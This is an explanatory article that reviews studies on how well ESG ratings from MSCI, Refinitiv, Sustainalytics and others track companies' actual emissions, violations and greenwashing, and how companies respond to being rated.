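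Splitting the ESG funds by type shows that most belonged to groups that did better than the comparison funds. General ESG funds, which made up 66% of the sample, held companies with lower direct emissions intensity than their managers' other funds, by 21% of the average fund's figure. For "impact" funds, another 11% of the sample, the difference was 37%. The overall average hid this result because it included the remaining funds, which specialised in sectors such as clean energy and water and had a much higher but very uncertain estimate. A clean energy fund may own electricity companies, which emit far more per dollar of revenue than software companies do, even if they are building wind farms.

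Funds with Morningstar's "Low Carbon" designation also held companies with about 21% lower direct emissions intensity, though the statistical evidence was weaker. This is unsurprising, since Morningstar awards the designation partly on the basis of emissions, but it suggests that a narrow label based on a measured outcome can be accurate.

Raghunandan and Rajgopal then tested ratings from KLD and Thomson Reuters, whose ratings business later became Refinitiv, by comparing each company with itself in other years. Scores rose when a company disclosed more information, and Thomson Reuters' score was about four points higher in years when the company disclosed its direct emissions. Neither rater's scores fell when a company paid more in federal penalties or rose when its emissions intensity fell. Companies with consistently good records could still have consistently good scores, which a comparison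 over time would not detect. But the results suggest that changes in a company's rating mostly reflect what it reports.

### Scores and carbon emissions

Other researchers have tested the ratings against carbon emissions alone, which are easier to compare across companies than labour practices or spills. *Green Dilution* (2023), by the stock index firm Scientific Beta, used the broadest sample. It compared 25 scores from three raters with the emissions intensity of 1,470 large and medium-sized companies in developed countries from 2013 to 2019, counting direct emissions and those from bought energy. The table shows the average rank correlations, which compare companies' rankings rather than their exact figures. A correlation close to −1 would mean that higher scores went with lower emissions intensity.

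| Rater | Environmental scores | Social scores | Governance scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSCI | −0.24 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Refinitiv | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Moody's | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

Only MSCI's environmental scores had a noticeable link in the right direction. The link was strongest for the waste management score, at −0.40, and was only −0.17 for the climate change score.

The study is better known for its portfolio experiment. A portfolio that gave more weight to companies with low emissions intensity had an average intensity of 44 tonnes per million dollars of revenue, compared with 197 for an ordinary market index. The researchers then built 78 portfolios that used ESG scores as well, and measured how much of the improvement they lost:

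green dilution = 1 − (reduction with ESG scores ÷ reduction with carbon data alone)

Portfolios weighted by carbon data alone reduced carbon intensity by 77.9%. Portfolios that gave equal weight to carbon and a single MSCI score reduced it by 30.2% on average, so they lost 61% of the reduction (1 − 30.2 ÷ 77.9). Across all 78 portfolios and two measures of greenness, this loss, or dilution, averaged 92%.

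The 92% figure reflects both the quality of the ESG scores and how the researchers mixed the criteria. Random numbers in place of the scores would also have diluted the portfolios, because any unrelated criterion moves money away from low-carbon companies. When the researchers excluded the companies with the lowest ESG scores and weighted the rest by carbon alone, they lost less than 1.5% of the improvement. The correlations are better evidence about the ratings. The trade press claimed more than either result shows, as in Sustainability Beat's *High-scoring ESG companies have similar pollution rates to lower-ranked peers* (2023). Carbon relative to revenue measures only one kind of pollution and doesn't cover toxic waste or oil spills.

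*Limits to Private Climate Change Mitigation* (Elmalt, Igan and Kirti, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, covers a much smaller group of companies that matters more to the climate: 52 investor-owned fossil fuel and cement producers in 20 countries, followed from 2002 to 2017. These companies accounted for more than a quarter of global emissions over the period.

Their emissions data came from the Climate Accountability Institute, a non-profit that calculated emissions from the amount of fuel each company produced, not from what companies chose to disclose about carbon. The totals include emissions from customers burning the fuel. In 2017, for example, Shell produced 666 million barrels of oil. At 0.3714 tonnes of carbon dioxide per barrel, that comes to 247 million tonnes, and its gas added another 208 million.

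Elmalt and colleagues compared growth in emissions with Refinitiv's scores, controlling for each company's finances and for national economic conditions. Emissions grew 1.1 percentage points per year more slowly at companies whose scores were one standard deviation higher. When they compared companies only with others in the same country, or each company only with itself in other years, the link shrank and was no longer statistically significant. The environmental score and its emissions component were essentially unrelated to emissions growth. The link came mainly from the governance score.

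With only 52 companies, the study could have missed a modest effect, so the researchers calculated how much their largest estimated effect would matter if it were real and causal. At the growth rates they used, the world had about 14 years before the odds of keeping warming below 1.5°C fell under 50%. An enormous improvement of two standard deviations in every company's score would add about two years.

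Treepongkaruna, Au Yong and colleagues (2024), in *Greenwashing, Carbon Emission, and ESG*, studied large American companies across all industries from 2005 to 2018. They had nearly 7,500 annual observations, of which about 4,600 had enough data for the main analysis. In simplified form, they estimated:

emissions intensity this year = a × last year's score + b × last year's emissions intensity + controls

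The controls included industry, year, size, profits, debt, investment and the make-up of the board. The study counted only direct emissions. It used the logarithm of emissions intensity, so a small value of a can be read as a proportional change. For Refinitiv's overall score, a was −0.001. A score 20 points higher, about one standard deviation, was associated with an intensity about 2% lower the next year, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. For the environmental score, a rounded to zero.

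Among companies with above-median environmental scores, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 2% higher emissions intensity. Among the other companies, it was associated with about 4% lower intensity, though the evidence for this was weaker.

The study is evidence that the score is a poor forecast of decarbonisation, but it does not establish Treepongkaruna and colleagues' conclusion that companies use ratings for publicity and are not genuinely committed to climate action. The formula includes last year's intensity, which strongly predicts this year's, so it tests whether scores predict changes. A company that had always been clean and had always scored well would contribute little to the estimate of a. The researchers also mention that some companies may want to cut emissions but lack the technology.

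### What a weak correlation can mean

An ESG score covers many topics, so it would be unreasonable to expect the whole score to follow one of them closely. Felix Goltz, Scientific Beta's research director, made this point when he told reporters, according to Sustainability Beat, that a high-emitting company can be very good at governance or employee satisfaction. If the parts of a score are unrelated to one another and have the same spread, the correlation between the total and one part is:

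correlation = weight of that part ÷ √(sum of all the squared weights)

If a total has ten equally weighted parts that are uncorrelated and vary equally, each part's correlation with the total is 1 ÷ √10, or 0.32. A rater could therefore measure carbon perfectly and still produce a total only weakly related to it. This doesn't explain weak results from scores that cover only emissions. Treepongkaruna and colleagues found that Refinitiv's emissions score did no better than its overall score at predicting lower emissions.

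Comparing companies within industries can also hide a real relationship. In the invented example below, a rater gives 8 to the cleaner company in each industry and 4 to the dirtier one.

| Industry | Emissions intensity of the company scoring 8 | Emissions intensity of the company scoring 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 4 | 8 |
| Retail | 20 | 40 |
| Airlines | 800 | 1,000 |
| Electricity | 2,000 | 4,000 |

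The rater has put the companies in the right order within each industry, but the rank correlation across all eight is only −0.22, because a software company with a poor score emits far less per dollar than an airline with a good one. With more industries, the correlation would be even closer to zero.

Refinitiv compares companies within their industries on environmental and social topics, so its near-zero correlations in Scientific Beta's study are not strong evidence against it. MSCI's scores for individual issues subtract points for being in a dangerous line of business, which may be why its environmental scores did somewhat better. Industry differences explain the results of the other two carbon studies less well, because Treepongkaruna and colleagues controlled for industry and Elmalt and colleagues studied companies in very similar businesses.

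The choice between total emissions and emissions intensity, which is emissions divided by revenue, also matters. If a company doubles its revenue while its emissions rise by 50%, its intensity falls by 25%. A rise in the price of oil lowers an oil producer's intensity even if its emissions don't change, because it earns more from the same barrels. Total emissions mostly reflect company size. Elmalt and colleagues partly avoided this problem by looking at growth in total emissions. They also repeated the analysis with emissions relative to revenue and to assets, and found the link with ratings just as weak or weaker.

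Size can distort almost any of these comparisons, because large companies tend to score better and also have more opportunities to do harm. In Treepongkaruna and colleagues' data, a company with 2.7 times the assets of another scored, on average, 2.6 points higher on its environmental rating the next year, even when both started with the same score and emissions intensity. Larger companies can afford bigger reporting departments, and some may also have better programmes.

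Suppose that every workplace has a 2% chance of a safety violation in a given year. A company with five workplaces has about a 10% chance of at least one violation, and a company with 100 has about an 87% chance, though both are equally safe to work in. Raghunandan and Rajgopal's main measure was whether a company had any violation. They controlled for the size of each fund, but not for the size of the companies in it. If ESG funds preferred large companies, some of the extra labour violations could reflect how many workplaces those companies had. The study provides stronger support for its claim that the ESG label did not lead investors to companies with fewer labour violations.

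### Evidence in the ratings' favour

Some studies find that ratings predict later conduct. *Effectiveness of the KLD Social Ratings as a Measure of Workforce Diversity*, an article in *Business & Society*, reports that KLD's ratings on diversity and governance measured past performance and predicted future performance. It also found signs that the ratings reflected differences in management that past performance did not fully explain. KLD may have had an easier task here than with pollution, because the number of women on a board is easy to count and boards change slowly.

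Treepongkaruna and colleagues cite a study by Li and Xu (2024) of Chinese listed companies from 2010 to 2020, which found that better ratings from SynTao Green Finance, a Chinese rater, were associated with lower carbon emissions. Li and Xu suggest that good ratings made it easier for companies to raise money and reduced conflicts between managers and owners. The results could differ from the American ones because of the rater, the country or the method.

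Most of the favourable evidence concerns bad publicity. *Stock Price Reactions to ESG News*, a summary by the asset manager Mirova, describes research by George Serafeim and Aaron Yoon on thousands of companies up to 2018. They combined scores from MSCI, Sustainalytics and Thomson Reuters, and found that companies with higher scores tended to receive more positive ESG news afterwards. A Fordham University thesis, *Do ESG Ratings and Violation Records Complement or Substitute Each Other?*, found that American companies had fewer negative news events later if their ratings were higher, and more if they had more past violations. Ratings and violation records each added information the other lacked, and environmental scores helped to predict environmental incidents in particular.

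Moody's reached a similar conclusion from data on more than 3,000 listed companies between 2013 and 2019. RepRisk (2022), which sells data on ESG incidents, reported Moody's estimate that "substantial" ESG policies would reduce the number of incidents at a $100 billion company by 18%. Both firms had a commercial interest in the result. Companies also choose their own policies, so well-run companies may adopt more of them and have fewer incidents for other reasons.

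These findings are consistent with the weak results for carbon. A company can avoid bad press while its emissions rise, because routine emissions from a power station are rarely news. Ratings may therefore be better at identifying companies that avoid scandals than companies that do little damage. That would be useful to an investor worried about sudden losses.

However, news is a less independent check than a government record. Raters use news to score controversies, and some companies attract critical coverage year after year, so a rating can predict future coverage partly because it reflects past coverage. A company with a large communications department may also be good at both answering raters' questions and getting favourable coverage. The thesis partly addresses the first problem, since the ratings still added information when it accounted for past violations, but past violations are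 not the same as past coverage.

By contrast, *Managing corporate controversies*, an analysis by another asset manager, Schroders, found that conventional ESG ratings had "no clear predictive value" for high-profile controversies. Such controversies are rare, which makes them harder to predict than routine bad news and leaves fewer cases to test a rating on.

### Volkswagen

Critics of ESG ratings cite the Volkswagen scandal most often. In September 2015, the Dow Jones Sustainability Indices named Volkswagen the world's most sustainable carmaker. RobecoSAM produced the ranking and scored companies largely on their answers to a detailed questionnaire. Later that month, the EPA accused Volkswagen of cheating on emissions tests. Software in its diesel cars detected when a car was being officially tested and switched the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times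 the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and the index provider removed the company in October.

The Volkswagen case shows that a top ranking does not rule out serious misconduct, but it cannot show how often ratings fail. Suppose that 1,000 companies have top ratings and 1% of them have a major scandal each year, compared with 2% of companies with poor ratings. The ratings would be informative, but critics could still cite about ten scandals at top-rated companies every year. Judging the ratings requires counting scandals at low-rated companies too, as well as highly rated companies that had none. People remember Volkswagen because its ranking contrasted so sharply with its conduct, so it is a poor guide to the typical case.

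The Volkswagen case is more useful as evidence about outcome measures, because the official test figures for its diesels' nitrogen oxide emissions were false. The weak results for ESG ratings are a natural reason to ignore policies and questionnaires and score companies on measured results, but a rater who relied on those figures would also have thought well of the diesels.

The test was vulnerable because a car could detect its standard conditions. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by fitting portable equipment to cars and measuring their exhaust on ordinary roads. They were working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group that had expected American diesels to be clean.

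## Separating what firms promise from what they deliver

An ESG rating adds a company's promises to its results, so a company can score well mostly on promises. This could largely explain why ratings are only weakly linked to outcomes. Raghunandan and Rajgopal found that scores rise with disclosure but not with a cleaner record, which supports this explanation, though they tested only overall scores. Two research teams have since used the underlying data to score what companies claim separately from what they do.

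### High scores and accusations of greenwashing

Kathan, Utz and colleagues (2025), in *What you see is not what you get*, looked for greenwashing, which means presenting a company as greener than it is, at 848 companies from the STOXX Europe 600 share index between 2015 and 2023. Research assistants searched the web, campaign groups' sites and social media for accusations against each company and found 417 cases, counting each company at most once per year. Four other researchers rated the severity of each case from 0 to 1. The average was 0.70, and a rating of 0.75 describes accusations that nobody has fully substantiated, so many of the cases are allegations rather than proven deception.

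The table divides the companies into quarters by their ESG score from the London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG), which now owns Refinitiv's ratings. It then divides each quarter by company size.

| LSEG score | Smallest companies | Second quarter | Third quarter | Largest companies | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 0 | 6 | 6 | 11 | 23 |
| Second quarter | 2 | 4 | 13 | 19 | 38 |
| Third quarter | 9 | 14 | 27 | 59 | 109 |
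| Highest quarter | 7 | 24 | 77 | 138 | 246 |

Companies in the top quarter by score faced an accusation in 16.8% of the years studied, compared with 1.6% in the bottom quarter. But size matters about as much as the score. The four groups of largest companies had 227 cases in total, and the four groups of smallest companies had 18.

In every size column, the highest-scoring quarter has more cases than the lowest-scoring quarter, which suggests that size does not fully explain the difference. However, the table does not hold size constant. Highly rated companies tend to be bigger, so the "largest" companies in the highest-scoring quarter are probably much larger than the "largest" in the lowest-scoring quarter.

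Public attention also affects the count, because the search could find only cases in which somebody had accused a firm. Campaigners have more reason to examine a well-known oil company than an obscure software supplier. The number of cases rose from 18 in 2015 to 94 in 2022, but it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from greater interest in greenwashing rather than more of it.

Part of the link with ESG scores also comes from how severity is defined. A heavy polluter that makes no green claims gets a severity of 0, since it has not misled anyone. Companies raise their ESG scores partly by publishing green claims, which gives critics more to challenge. The study is good evidence that a high score does not protect an investor from greenwashing accusations, but much weaker evidence that highly rated companies do more damage.

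### Apparent and real environmental performance

To test this further, Kathan and colleagues used a model that compares a company's apparent environmental performance with its real performance in three areas.

| Area | Apparent performance | Real performance |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions | Emissions target; environmental partnerships | Emissions intensity of its own operations and of the energy it buys |
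| Environmental governance | Eco-friendly products; restoration projects | Incidents of misleading communication; incidents at suppliers |
| Resource use | Water and energy efficiency policies | Incidents of wasted energy; incidents of damage to landscapes |

In simplified form:

greenwashing risk = sum over the three areas of (apparent − real), counting only areas where apparent is higher

The researchers weighted the indicators to best reproduce the severity ratings, then compared apparent and real performance with ESG scores. LSEG's scores had a correlation of 0.57 with apparent performance and −0.26 with real performance. For Bloomberg's scores, the correlations were 0.38 and −0.18. Average apparent performance rose by about 40% between 2015 and 2023, while real performance barely changed.

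The Bloomberg figures are the fairer test of apparent performance, because the indicators for it came from LSEG's own data. The negative correlations with real performance are less convincing. RepRisk incident counts carry 87% of the total weight on real performance, and the researchers did not adjust them for company size. A large company can therefore look worse than an equally well-run small one, and it probably also has a higher ESG score.

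The paper's approach is also somewhat circular, since an incident of "misleading communication" is close to an accusation of greenwashing. The paper describes reversing the incident counts so that higher means better, but mentions no such step for emissions intensity. Without that step, the model would treat higher emissions intensity as better performance.

The model correctly identified 75% of the greenwashing cases and 82% of the other company-years. Because cases are rare, this produced roughly 310 correct flags and 990 false ones, so only about a quarter of the flags were correct. A simpler measure that many researchers use did even worse. It subtracts a company's ESG score from its disclosure score, on the theory that a greenwasher discloses a lot and performs badly. The quarter of companies with the highest values had 98 of the 391 cases, which is what picking companies at random would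 give.

Attention from financial analysts seems to have a different effect from attention from campaigners. When more analysts followed a company, the gap between its apparent and real performance tended to be smaller the next year, especially at companies with high emissions. Analysts may make exaggeration harder, but they may also prefer to follow companies that exaggerate less.

### Scoring aspirations and performance separately

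Dennis Bams and Bram van der Kroft, two finance researchers, applied the same idea to social as well as environmental topics, and to companies worldwide. In *Tilting the wrong firms?* (2022), they interpreted the results as evidence that companies inflate their ratings with promises they don't keep. In a February 2026 version with the same main title, they argued instead that the promises are an early stage of real change.

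Both versions sort 169 indicators from LSEG's database into aspirations and performance. Aspirations are a company's reporting, policies, protocols and targets, which the 2022 version called "promised" performance. Performance consists of measured results and controversies.

Protocols are the hardest to classify. The researchers count safety training as an aspiration because the data record only whether a company offers it, not whether it prevents injuries. That is reasonable, but a company that trains its workers has done more than one that has only written a policy, so the "aspirations" category includes some real conduct.

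To avoid choosing weights, they rank companies by a rule called weak dominance. Company A outranks company B if it is at least as good on every indicator and better on at least one. Then:

score = number of companies in the industry that it outranks − number that outrank it

The researchers rescale the result to run from 0 to 10. If one haulage company has fewer injuries and lower emissions than a second, it outranks the second. A third company with the fewest injuries but the highest emissions neither outranks the other two nor is outranked by them. This ranking doesn't require anyone to decide how many injuries are worth a tonne of carbon.

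However, the rule ignores many real differences between companies. If independent coin tosses decided which of two companies did better on each of ten indicators, one company would outrank the other only about once in 500 comparisons. Real indicators tend to be correlated, especially those for policies, which companies often announce in the same report. The aspiration score therefore probably distinguishes between companies better than the performance score does, which would make ratings look more closely related to aspirations even if raters cared equally about both.

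The 2022 version checked the scores against RepRisk's ratings, which rely on news, as some of LSEG's data do. The 2026 version used the EPA's records of heavy manufacturers in the United States, which are more independent. Companies whose plants released more toxic chemicals relative to revenue tended to have lower performance scores, but their aspiration scores were unrelated to these releases. Companies with better performance scores also had fewer and smaller environmental fines, while those with higher aspiration scores had larger fines, perhaps because they announced new policies after getting into trouble.

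Aspiration scores also rose with the number of pollution prevention activities that companies reported to the EPA. This is evidence that companies act on their aspirations, although there was no visible link between aspirations and lower toxic releases. The check supports the scores on industrial pollution, but not on topics such as privacy or labour practices.

### What the ratings follow

The 2026 version compares the scores with ratings from four raters, including FTSE, a stock index provider that LSEG owns. The table shows how many standard deviations higher a rating was when a company's aspirations or performance were one standard deviation higher. Most of the figures are the paper's estimates converted to this scale.

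| Rater | Aspirations, across companies | Performance, across companies | Aspirations, same company over time | Performance, same company over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSCI | 0.39 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| FTSE | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.02 |
| S&P | 0.55 | −0.06 | 0.06 | −0.01 |
| Sustainalytics | 0.19 | −0.05 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

Companies with more policies and targets clearly get better ratings, but there is no clear link between ratings and results. The link with policies and targets is much weaker within the same company over time, so most of it comes from lasting differences between companies. A company that adds policies is therefore unlikely to see its rating jump.

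A separate test with raw data reduces the worry about the coarse performance score. When a company adopted a carbon emissions target, its S&P rating rose by about 0.33 points out of 10. By the paper's estimates, halving its actual emissions would have raised the rating by at most 0.015 points. For the other three raters, the link between ratings and actual emissions was too small to distinguish from zero.

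### Two versions of one paper

Both versions agree that ratings mainly follow aspirations. They differ on whether the aspirations lead to anything.

| | December 2022 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7,232, from 2003 to 2020 | 9,130, from 2003 to 2022 |
| Annual observations | 31,832 | 67,258 |
| Ratings tested | Refinitiv, MSCI, FTSE | MSCI, FTSE, S&P, Sustainalytics |
| Test of whether promises come true | Compares different companies of similar size in the same country | Compares each company with itself in other years |
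| Link between performance and promises made 1 year earlier | −0.09 | 0.05 |
| 5 years earlier | −0.07 | 0.01 |
| 10 years earlier | −0.04 | 0.01 |
| 15 years earlier | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Interpretation | Ratings are inflated | Companies are in transition |

The results probably changed sign mainly because the comparison changed, although the larger sample may also have contributed. As an example with invented figures, suppose a steelmaker with old plants and another with modern ones both raise their aspirations.

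| Company | Aspirations before | Performance before | Aspirations after | Performance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old plants | 7 | 3.0 | 9 | 3.1 |
| Modern plants | 3 | 6.0 | 5 | 6.1 |

Within the same group, companies that promise more can perform worse than those that promise less, as in the 2022 version, even if each company improves slightly after promising more, as in the 2026 version.

The 2026 version also classes 20% of companies as already sustainable, 6% as unsustainable and not in transition, and the other 74% as in transition. The last label is generous, since it covers companies with middling performance even if they have no plans to change. It also covers companies with very poor performance, unless their aspirations are in the bottom fifth too. According to the paper's introduction, the test of whether promises come true uses only the companies in transition, though this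 restriction does not appear in the results table.

### How well each reading fits the evidence

The 2022 version does not establish that companies broke their promises. Companies with the worst problems may promise the most because regulators and investors demand it. In that version's estimates, greenhouse gas promises made one to five years earlier were associated with slightly better results, and the link for wastewater was positive at every interval.

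Bams and van der Kroft also built a portfolio of the top-rated 10% of companies in each industry and reported that it had 217% more controversies and 40% more emissions than a benchmark portfolio without "sin" stocks. The controversy figures mostly count whether a company had a controversy, which penalises large companies. The emissions figure averages several pollutants, but carbon emissions relative to assets were 39% lower.

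The problem with the 2026 reading is timing. If results take years to arrive, old promises should predict them better than new ones. Instead, the link is strongest after one year, fades over the next three, and is close to zero after that. Even at its strongest, the link is small. A company that raised its aspirations by one point out of 10 could expect its performance to be 0.05 points higher a year later.

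Bams and van der Kroft attribute the pattern to companies having only recently begun to carry out their promises. But the one-year estimate combines promises from the whole period, including the 2000s. To show that companies have become more reliable, the researchers would need to compare promises from, say, 2008 and 2018 after the same number of years.

Better disclosure could produce the same pattern. The average share of women employees in the data is 15%, so low that the dataset probably records a zero for companies that published no figure. If so, a company that starts publishing more information will appear to improve at about the same time as it adopts new policies.

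The results also vary by topic. The one-year link was 0.19 for green investments, 0.06 for greenhouse gases and −0.01 for health and safety. "Performance" on green investments appears to mean measures such as environmental spending and green buildings, so the strongest evidence that companies keep their promises is about spending rather than reducing pollution. There was little sign of follow-through on business ethics, labour practices or privacy.

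Supply chain performance best fits the idea that improvement follows promises after a delay. Performance was worse for about five years after a company raised its aspirations and better from the seventh year to the fourteenth. Companies that start checking their suppliers may find more abuses at first and fix them later. Companies might also make promises when conditions are unusually bad, which would produce the same pattern as conditions returned to normal.

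Patents provide some evidence of real effort. Bams and van der Kroft found that companies in transition obtained about 7% more climate-related patents the next year when investors who had signed the United Nations' Principles for Responsible Investment held a stake one standard deviation larger. A patent is harder to fake than a policy, but it does not cut emissions until somebody uses it. The researchers found no such effect at companies outside the transition group, but they had only 338 observations of sustainable companies and 55 of unsustainable ones, too few to rule out an effect of the same size.

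The two versions provide much stronger evidence that ratings reward aspirations than for either account of what happens next. Companies that raise their aspirations seem to improve a little on some environmental topics, but the research has not shown that larger improvements follow later.

### Telling an early promise from an empty one

Suppose two cement companies pledge in 2025 to halve their emissions by 2035. One has a plan for doing it, while the other has no plan and made the pledge to get a better rating. Their targets are identical and neither has cut its emissions yet, so a rater who looks only at targets and current results cannot tell them apart.

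The rater first needs a promise specific enough to check, unlike "We aim to be a leader in sustainability." It should include the starting figure, the deadline, and whether it covers total emissions or emissions per tonne of cement. It should also specify how to count emissions from a plant the company sells, since a sale lowers the seller's emissions without reducing the world's.

Next, the rater needs to see steps that cost money and are hard to reverse, such as a signed contract for a new kiln. These matter most early in a long project. If emissions fell in a straight line, the company would be at 75% of its starting level by 2030, but an honest company might replace its kilns in 2033 and show almost no reduction before then. A rater who insisted on steady progress would call that company's promise empty. Waiting until 2035 to judge would give a dishonest company ten years of credit. Contracts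 and construction work help the rater distinguish honest companies from dishonest ones before then.

If a recession cuts cement production by 20%, emissions will fall at both companies whatever they intended. A rater should therefore also compare their results with those of similar companies that made no pledge, using measurements that someone outside the company has checked.

Finally, the rater needs a permanent record of each company's earlier promises, including those it missed, weakened or withdrew, as AI developers have done with some safety pledges. If a company can replace a missed 2025 target with a new one for 2035 and get full credit again, its rating will never reflect the miss. Publishing separate scores for promises and performance, instead of one combined score, would help readers see how long a company has been promising without delivering.

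## How firms, raters and regulators behave once scores matter

If investors choose shares by rating, a company benefits from a better grade whether it earns it by cutting emissions or by publishing a policy about them. Raters are under pressure too, because they need to keep their customers. Several studies have tracked how companies and raters respond to these pressures over time.

### What happens after a rating changes

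In theory, ratings improve conduct through the stock market. Investors buy shares in highly rated companies and avoid the rest, which pushes up the highly rated companies' share prices. Those companies can then raise money more cheaply and grow faster, so companies with poor ratings have a reason to reform.

Berg, Heeb and Kölbel (2023) tested this in *The Economic Impact of ESG Ratings* on 3,665 listed American companies, whose MSCI ratings changed 4,679 times between 2013 and 2020. They tracked each company before and after a change and compared it with companies whose ratings did not change at that time.

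| What they measured | After a downgrade | After an upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the company that ESG funds owned, two years later | 13.1% lower | 17.1% higher |
| Share returns, compared with what they would otherwise have been | 2.4% lower after a year, 3.8% lower after 19 months | No clear change after a year, 2.6% higher after 22 months |
| Capital investment over two years | No clear change | No clear change |
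| MSCI's score for environmental management | No clear change | No clear change |
| MSCI's score for social management | Lower, but already falling beforehand | No clear change |
| MSCI's score for governance | Higher | Lower |

Funds responded slowly, adjusting their holdings over two years. This suggests that their managers were following rules, such as a minimum average rating for the fund, rather than treating the new grade as news about the company. The ESG funds in the study owned less than 0.2% of the market, so their trades may not explain the whole fall in returns. Berg, Heeb and Kölbel acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the change in holdings caused the change in prices.

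A change in Sustainalytics' method provides cleaner evidence that ratings themselves can move prices, because many companies' ratings changed although the companies had not. *Investor Reliance on ESG Ratings and Stock Price Performance* (Rzeźnik, Hanley and Pelizzon, 2022) found that a rating decline of one standard deviation moved returns by about 1% in a month. The effect was temporary and came mostly from small investors who relied on the ratings blindly. Some of the affected companies responded by buying back their own shares, which supports the share price but doesn't help workers or the environment.

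The evidence for the second half of the theory was much weaker. Companies did not invest more after an upgrade or less after a downgrade, and only their governance scores changed in response. Berg, Heeb and Kölbel suggest that governance reforms are cheaper and less controversial than environmental or social ones.

However, the governance scores could have moved back even if the companies had changed nothing. Suppose a company's governance deserves a 5.5 and an analyst mistakenly gives it 6.2, which may be enough to earn the company an upgrade. When a later review gives it 5.6, the company will seem to have become complacent. The reverse can happen after a downgrade. The study also used MSCI's own scores for management practices, so it did not test whether companies reduced their emissions or injuries.

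Bad publicity may put more pressure on companies than a lower grade does. Berg, Heeb and Kölbel cite research by Gantchev, Giannetti and Li (2022), who found that companies in many countries improved their environmental and social practices after negative news about them, and that the environmental effects were large. News about a spill identifies a specific problem, whereas a company may be downgraded because a competitor improved.

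### How companies respond to poor scores

The best evidence that ratings can reduce harm comes from an early study, *How firms respond to being rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010), which looked at several hundred companies around the time that KLD began to rate many companies it had not covered before. Companies that received poor environmental ratings later cut their toxic emissions more than companies with better ratings or none. The difference came mainly from companies in highly regulated industries and those with cheap ways to improve. The cuts were measured in pounds of chemicals reported to the government, so the response went beyond publishing new policies.

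KLD had a second, less welcome effect on corporate giving. It rated a company as generous if it gave at least 1.5% of its pre-tax profits to charity, and it hoped that the others would give more. *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022), by Ben Lewis and Chad Carlos, reports that the others did not respond, while the "generous" companies cut their giving by about a quarter, from just over 2% of profits to about 1.5%. Lewis and Carlos think managers feared that shareholders would see the rating as a sign of waste. But the average fell to almost exactly KLD's threshold, so some companies may have learned that they were giving more than the rating required.

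More recent studies have found changes mainly in reporting. Until April 2020, Refinitiv gave companies half marks for information they did not publish. It then started giving them zero and recalculated past scores the same way. In *Do Firms Care About ESG Ratings?*, Kiesel and Schnitzler (2024) followed 6,149 companies from 2018 to 2023. The new rule lowered the scores of 86% of them, and the average score fell by 7.8 points out of 100.

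Among the companies that lost more than ten points, the share that had published a sustainability report rose from 40% to more than 80% in two years. The share with a sustainability committee rose from under 40% to 60%. These companies also became more likely to answer S&P Global's questionnaire, and their S&P scores rose along with their Refinitiv scores. They did not become more likely to join the UN Global Compact.

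Kiesel and Schnitzler do not claim that the new method caused all this, because the companies had begun to report more before 2020. Investors and governments were demanding more reports at the time, and companies that had published little had the most catching up to do. The study is stronger evidence that recovering a lost score took mostly paperwork.

The new method also raised the scores of many heavy polluters, since they tended to have well-established reporting. These companies later reduced their emissions intensity, but the results for total emissions were not statistically significant. Companies that had just begun reporting might also cut emissions later, but nobody could tell from their new scores whether they would.

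Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2024), in *ESG Ratings Management*, found a much faster response. They used monthly Sustainalytics data from 2009 to 2019, when its ratings were weighted sums of dozens of criteria. When Sustainalytics gave a criterion one percentage point more weight, companies' scores on it rose in the same month, by about 14% of a typical change. The effect was largest for preparedness criteria. Many of these measured whether a company had a policy on a topic such as money laundering or data privacy, and a company can write a simple policy in a few weeks.

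The researchers then checked whether the part of a score that moved with the weights predicted anything outside the rating. It did not predict fewer damaging incidents in RepRisk's data over the next year, and they found little sign that it predicted changes in how companies released, recycled or treated toxic chemicals over the next two years.

Cornaggia and Cornaggia conclude that companies influence their scores when Sustainalytics sends them a draft report for comment. The effect was stronger at companies with more ESG-focused investors, because these companies have more to gain from arguing their case. Sustainalytics' head of ESG research, Simon MacMahon, has said that some companies "forcefully argue for their point of view", but that new information does not always change a rating.

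Sustainalytics may instead have changed how it scored a criterion at the same time as it changed the weight. Scores did become more volatile in those months, as we would expect if it had. Cornaggia and Cornaggia object that a new scoring method should lower scores about as often as it raises them, but it could mostly raise them if, for example, the rater started giving partial credit on a criterion it had decided to take more seriously. Under either explanation, the higher scores did not reflect better conduct.

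Interviews with managers support the view that companies concentrate on reporting. Kiesel and Schnitzler cite Clementino and Perkins (2021), who interviewed people at 18 Italian companies and concluded that the companies mainly improved their disclosures. Slager and Gond (2022) covered 60 companies in several countries and often found symbolic changes.

The toxic emissions study is the exception, perhaps because KLD's environmental marks reflected companies' past emissions fairly well. A company that wanted to lose a bad mark therefore had a reason to pollute less. Refinitiv's score, by contrast, uses up to 186 data points, many of them yes-or-no questions such as whether the company has a water efficiency policy. A company can raise that score far more easily by answering "yes" to a few more questions than by rebuilding a factory.

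### What MSCI gave upgrades for

To find out what companies had done to earn better grades, Bloomberg journalists Simpson, Rathi and Kishan read MSCI's reports on 155 upgrades of large American companies in the S&P 500 between January 2020 and June 2021. They reported in *The ESG Mirage* (2021) that MSCI cited a reduction in total emissions as a key reason for only one upgrade.

According to Bloomberg's summary, the reasons MSCI cited at least once for upgrading a company included an annual employee survey, an anti-corruption policy, a recycling policy and awards as an employer. Environmental factors made up 26% of the reasons. Most of those concerned whether the company had enough water for its own operations, rather than whether it left enough for people nearby. The journalists also concluded that many companies had received upgrades without doing anything, because MSCI had changed its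 method or weights.

MSCI did not dispute that its ratings measure the risk the world poses to a company, and it defended its method as the most financially relevant. That defense is fair for the complaint about water, since a shortage can shut a factory. It is less convincing for employee surveys and awards, whose financial importance is not obvious.

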